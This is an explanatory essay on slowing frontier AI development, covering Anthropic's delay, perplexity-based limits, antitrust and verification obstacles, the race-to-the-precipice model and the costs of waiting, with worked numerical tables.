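Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it. The difference matters a great deal if new models arrive quickly, for example if a company finishes a better model every 90 days and each one lets its researchers work 25 percent faster than the last.

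| Wait before using the new model | Share of the 90 days spent with the old model | Research lost in the 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 3% |
| 60 days | 67% | 13% |
| 90 days | 100% | 20% |

With a 90-day wait, the company would always be working one model behind. Using a more detailed model of AI progress, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 90-day wait by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain and depend on the wait covering every improvement. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could shorten the effective wait by improving its models in many small steps.

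The six-week delay is only a partial stop, because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. If they stay there, the reassignment may slow Anthropic for longer than the delay does.

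Customers would have noticed little of this. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from September to early November, but it said it had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

In February Anthropic argued that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe, yet in November it unilaterally delayed a model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The old pledge could have stopped Anthropic for as long as its protections were inadequate, whereas Anthropic controls the new delay, which is short, like the biologists' pause of 1974.

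### A shared measure of progress

To agree on a limit, companies need a way to tell when a model has reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next.

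Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. OpenAI published scores for its own models for the first time, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several. The middle column below shows each score as a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

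| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct piece | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities that OpenAI expects |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Publishing the scores did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since rivals now have a clearer picture of its progress.

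Unlike a limit on computing power, the obvious alternative, perplexity reflects the gains companies keep making from the same computers. However, it misses much of what happens after pretraining, when developers train a model to reason and carry out tasks. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress between them (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

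In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, compared 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress to about half its speed, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts how well this applies to the leading companies' private models, and under a real cap those companies would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

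Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. A company could also make its score worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be highly capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter because it gives such text zero probability.

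A limit on scores would also be hard to set, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. OpenAI had to build the model before it could connect a score of 0.76 with new mathematics. A limit of 0.70 might stop companies too late, or long before there is any danger.

Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the proposal, but Anthropic prefers to test models' capabilities directly. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not named a specific measure and urged it to publish its own perplexity scores. Both measurements would be useful. Capability tests include what a model learns after pretraining, while perplexity can show that a more capable model is coming before it is finished.

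On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people and requiring evidence that safeguards are good enough before AI passes each new threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as OpenAI judges its own safeguards, but an outside body that controlled the thresholds could stop a company for a long time.

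### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown

In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). American antitrust law could make such a deal illegal. Courts are suspicious when competitors agree to produce less, because cartels raise prices that way, and companies that agreed to delay new models might also protect their profits from the old ones. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent even a pause meant for safety. He argued earlier, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of an investigation may discourage cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

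Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because a company that slows down alone makes no agreement. Legislation could avoid it too. *Coordinated Pausing* compares four arrangements, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and stop if they show dangerous capabilities. Companies under that legal duty would not need a deal with each other.

The US government had already shown in the summer of 2026 that it could make companies withhold models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, but through a defined process.

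Companies would also need to know whether their rivals were keeping their promises. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company uses a new model for research during the model's first 14 days, but embedded evaluators could help check. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

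In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees they work beside may soon want to join the company. If Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, they depend on the company they are checking. He thought the arrangement was more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this objection by calling for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

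An American law or an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead, and he also wants safety talks with China. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

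Investors have so far been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale ever, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days after trading began, it announced the delay, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay or the loss of major customers. The company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

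### Who should set the pace?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not write its own rules. He says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Trent goes further and calls pacing a moat, meaning a barrier that protects the leader from competitors.

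A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead. A rival that needs three months to match the leader's current model would need six if everyone worked at half speed. But Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden most newcomers. The suspicion also fits poorly with the November delay, because Anthropic slowed down without a guarantee that others would. Rojas reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Google had continued to update their models frequently.

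Amodei says Anthropic's example can pull rivals towards better safety practices, and that this works best when Anthropic leads. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to build superintelligence also pushes its rivals to race. He thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so getting others to match them is not worth the extra speed. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it does not always do so.

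Lifland welcomed the new measures but thinks they fall far short. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would want the country to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

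## How much caution does a lead in AI buy?

No company can keep its lead if it slows down alone for the year or two that Amodei wants, let alone the many years that Lifland expects. If a company is five months ahead and stops for two months while its rivals continue at the same speed, it will be three months ahead when it resumes. If it stops for six months, it will be one month behind.

A leader can also lose its lead without slowing down. A rival that steals a model's parameters catches up with that model at once. A rival can imitate a model by training its own on that model's answers, which is called *distillation*, or by reading what the leader publishes. It may also discover the same methods independently, which better security can't prevent, as GCHQ found with public-key cryptography.

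Some delays protect a lead. Anthropic put off its next model partly to guard its parameters better. Suppose a leader is five months ahead but has a 40 percent chance of losing its whole lead to theft, so its expected lead is three months. A six-week delay shortens the five-month lead to about 3.6 months. If security work done in that time lowers the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises slightly to 3.2 months.

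Secrecy protects against imitation, but it makes a slowdown harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but rivals have to take them largely on trust.

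### How large the gaps are

The gap between the leading American companies is hard to estimate because they keep some of their best models private. The best clue is that the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra came less than five months apart, though the gap between the companies may be smaller or larger in work other than hacking.

Better measurements exist for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that in July these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since July. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. On three new tests, it did about as well as Anthropic's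 Mythos 5, which dates from June.

So about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that matched a later Mythos on these tests. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it.

Estimates of China's lag vary more. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months, while a source who spoke to Reuters about the cryptography pause mentioned estimates of only 90 days.

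Test scores make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models trailing by 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

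These percentages are hard to convert into months, and they depend heavily on the test. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported in July that Moonshot's earlier model scored 32.2 percent on official hacking tests, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, a month after the overall gap had supposedly fallen to 6 percent. For a company deciding whether to wait, results on dangerous abilities matter more than an average over many easier tasks.

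| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies | Under 5 months | Time from Claude Mythos Preview to OpenAI's Astra |
| From the best closed models to the best open-weight ones | 4 to 7 months | AISI's hacking tests |
| Between American and Chinese companies | 3 to 12 months | Ahmed, Amodei and a Reuters source |

### A race in which safety costs speed

Subtracting a delay from a lead assumes that rivals carry on as before, but they might cut corners to overtake the leader. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger mathematically.

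Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of success. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Here e, which the paper calls *enmity*, is how much a team loses when another team wins. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

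Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by d. The most safety, s, that the leader can afford follows from the rival's choice:

1. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival then gets 1 − e. The rival's average result is s(1 − e), which equals s − se.
2. To overtake, the rival has to make up the difference d by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its average result is then about s − d.
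3. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − d is no greater than s − se. This means that s can be at most d/e.
4. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses d/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At 0.5, the rival would overtake, because it would get 0.3 by doing so and only 0.25 by letting the leader win. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken.

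Lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore helps as much as raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival that came close to AGI would also lower enmity if other companies believed it, because they would lose less if OpenAI won, or OpenAI would lose less if one of them did.

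The paper also compares races with different numbers of teams, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The chances of disaster below come from its formulas, with maximum capability set to 1 and enmity to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

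More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a second-place team close behind the leader, which is more likely in a larger field. The top two teams differ in capability by 0.33 on average in a field of two, but by 0.17 in a field of five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

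In the model, teams that know nothing about capability are always at least as safe as teams that know something. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while teams that know nothing all choose the same precautions, suited to an average race. But in the table, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, so the paper's abstract is not always right that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

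This complicates proposals such as Pachocki's, which ask companies to publish scores that would show rivals how close they are. But companies also need such information to agree on a limit and check that others keep to it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The exact numbers have no practical meaning, because nobody knows what real-world lead a value of 0.2 represents. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months, can learn from smaller accidents, and can use extra time to make safety measures less burdensome.

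A more serious problem is that every team in the model understands the danger. If a rival thought powerful AI was harmless, it would drop all precautions whenever that let it win. The leader could then stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level at or below its lead, d. With a lead of 0.2, that means a safety level of 0.2 at any level of enmity above zero. Convincing a rival that the danger is real could therefore help the leader more than a longer lead would.

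### What a delay costs in capability

METR's *time horizon* gives a rough way to convert a lead in months into a difference between two companies' models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if one company is t months behind another, its models' time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power t/3.6.

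| Time behind | Factor in task length |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.09 |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 1.8 |
| 5 months | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 5.7 |

The best public models had reached about 27 hours, so a company six weeks behind them would be at about 21 hours. That difference is noticeable but probably too small to drive most customers away, though being nine months behind would be far more serious.

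The calculation assumes that the company stops completely and then resumes at its old pace, while its rivals stay on the trend. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait set it back less than the calculation implies, because both were only partial stops. If a new model would make researchers 25 percent faster, two weeks without it would set the company back by less than three days of progress, or a factor of about 1.02.

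The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change would leave the six-week growth factor between about 1.27 and 1.34. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since consistent errors in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

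It is harder to say what a factor of 1.3 means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and the human times are comparable to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project.

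AI does less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

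If Naam is right, a leader that delays by six weeks gives up less than a factor of 1.3 in everyday work. It would still lose up to six weeks of its lead, but customers and rivals would notice less difference between the models.

### Is AI harder to slow than earlier technologies?

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gave three reasons why the history of restraint may make AI look easier to slow than it is. Several abandoned technologies needed long development with an uncertain payoff and produced nothing worth selling along the way. A single institution often controlled the work. The public disliked some of the technologies. He thought AI lacked these features or had them to a lesser degree.

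Researchers gave up little when they stopped pursuing mirror bacteria, because the goal was probably decades away and nobody was paying them for partial progress. An AI company can sell each model while it builds the next, so every delay costs it income. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with one decision because the government owned it. By contrast, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Most of these companies are too far behind to take first place soon, but any of them could limit how long the leaders can wait without losing their lead.

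Recursive self-improvement might make even a small lead decisive. METR's assessment suggested that AI might already have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) was surprised by how much research AI could do, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow self-improvement. He concludes that it "could go either way", but even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects it to become two to three times faster once AI does all the research.

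A faster pace doesn't automatically make a lead last longer. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when it builds a model that doubles its speed. By the time the rival builds a similar model, the leader has done what used to be six months of work. The rival now works twice as fast too, so it reaches that point three months later. The lead time hasn't changed, although the difference in capability has doubled. For the lead time to grow, the leader would need some other advantage, such as more computing power bought with its extra income.

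The difference in capability could still matter a great deal, for example if the leader's models could break into the rival's systems and the rival's models could not stop them. A pause also gives up more capability as progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a six-week delay would forgo a 1.7-fold increase in task length. A leader that plans to slow down only when its models become dangerous may therefore have the most to lose from a delay at that point.

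Other features make AI easier to slow than Maas's list suggests. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they all need huge numbers of advanced chips from a small group of suppliers. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments could use this supply chain to enforce limits. Large computing sites are also hard to hide because they take up a lot of land and need as much electricity as a town.

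The Admiralty could risk letting France go first partly because its attaché could watch the French shipyard. An observer outside a computing site learns much less, because a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A government that watched construction could still spot the largest projects long before they were ready and have time to respond, but it would not detect a better method that needed fewer chips.

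### What waiting costs everyone else

Even a delay that does not hurt the leader may lead to deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases. Amodei, who wants to slow down, accepts this. He wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped devise the race model, argued against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he found that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause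 briefly before using it fully.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the length of the delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Assume that safe AI would immediately prevent all these deaths, which strongly favors speed, that unsafe AI would kill everyone, and that the chance of catastrophe is now 10 percent.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Share of today's people who survive, on average |
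|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 90.0% |
| Wait one year | 9% | 90.3% |
| Wait ten years | 5% | 87.9% |

On these terms, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.08 points for six weeks and about 7 points for ten years. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to oppose an open-ended halt, but a weak one against delays like Anthropic's, provided the company uses the time well. People who also care about future generations would accept longer delays, because a catastrophe would prevent all later lives too.

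Carlsmith starts from the opposite worry, that AI could advance too quickly for people to make each new generation safe, because safety work takes time, and that they could lose control of it permanently. He calls it "burning a lead" when a company uses its lead to slow down alone. A company can do this without anyone else's consent, but it gains only as much time as its lead, and racing rivals may leave very little. A company can also drop out and accept falling behind, but the companies still racing remain just as dangerous.

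He therefore puts more hope in joint restraint, and he thinks the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma makes it look harder than it is. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a surviving world at 1 if it is in charge, 0.5 if its rival is, and 0.75 if neither dominates.

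| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| We rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The figure for both rushing assumes that each side is equally likely to finish first. Each side does better to rush if it expects its rival to rush, and to wait if it expects its rival to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A government that assumes its rival will race may therefore cause the race it fears. The result changes if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side would rush whatever its rival did.

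Carlsmith also accepts that restraint could make things worse. International limits might concentrate control over AI among very few actors, and a badly designed slowdown could help authoritarian governments gain ground. He mainly recommends building the ability to slow down before anyone knows whether they will need it, even though governments might later decide that the available ways of using it would do more harm than good.
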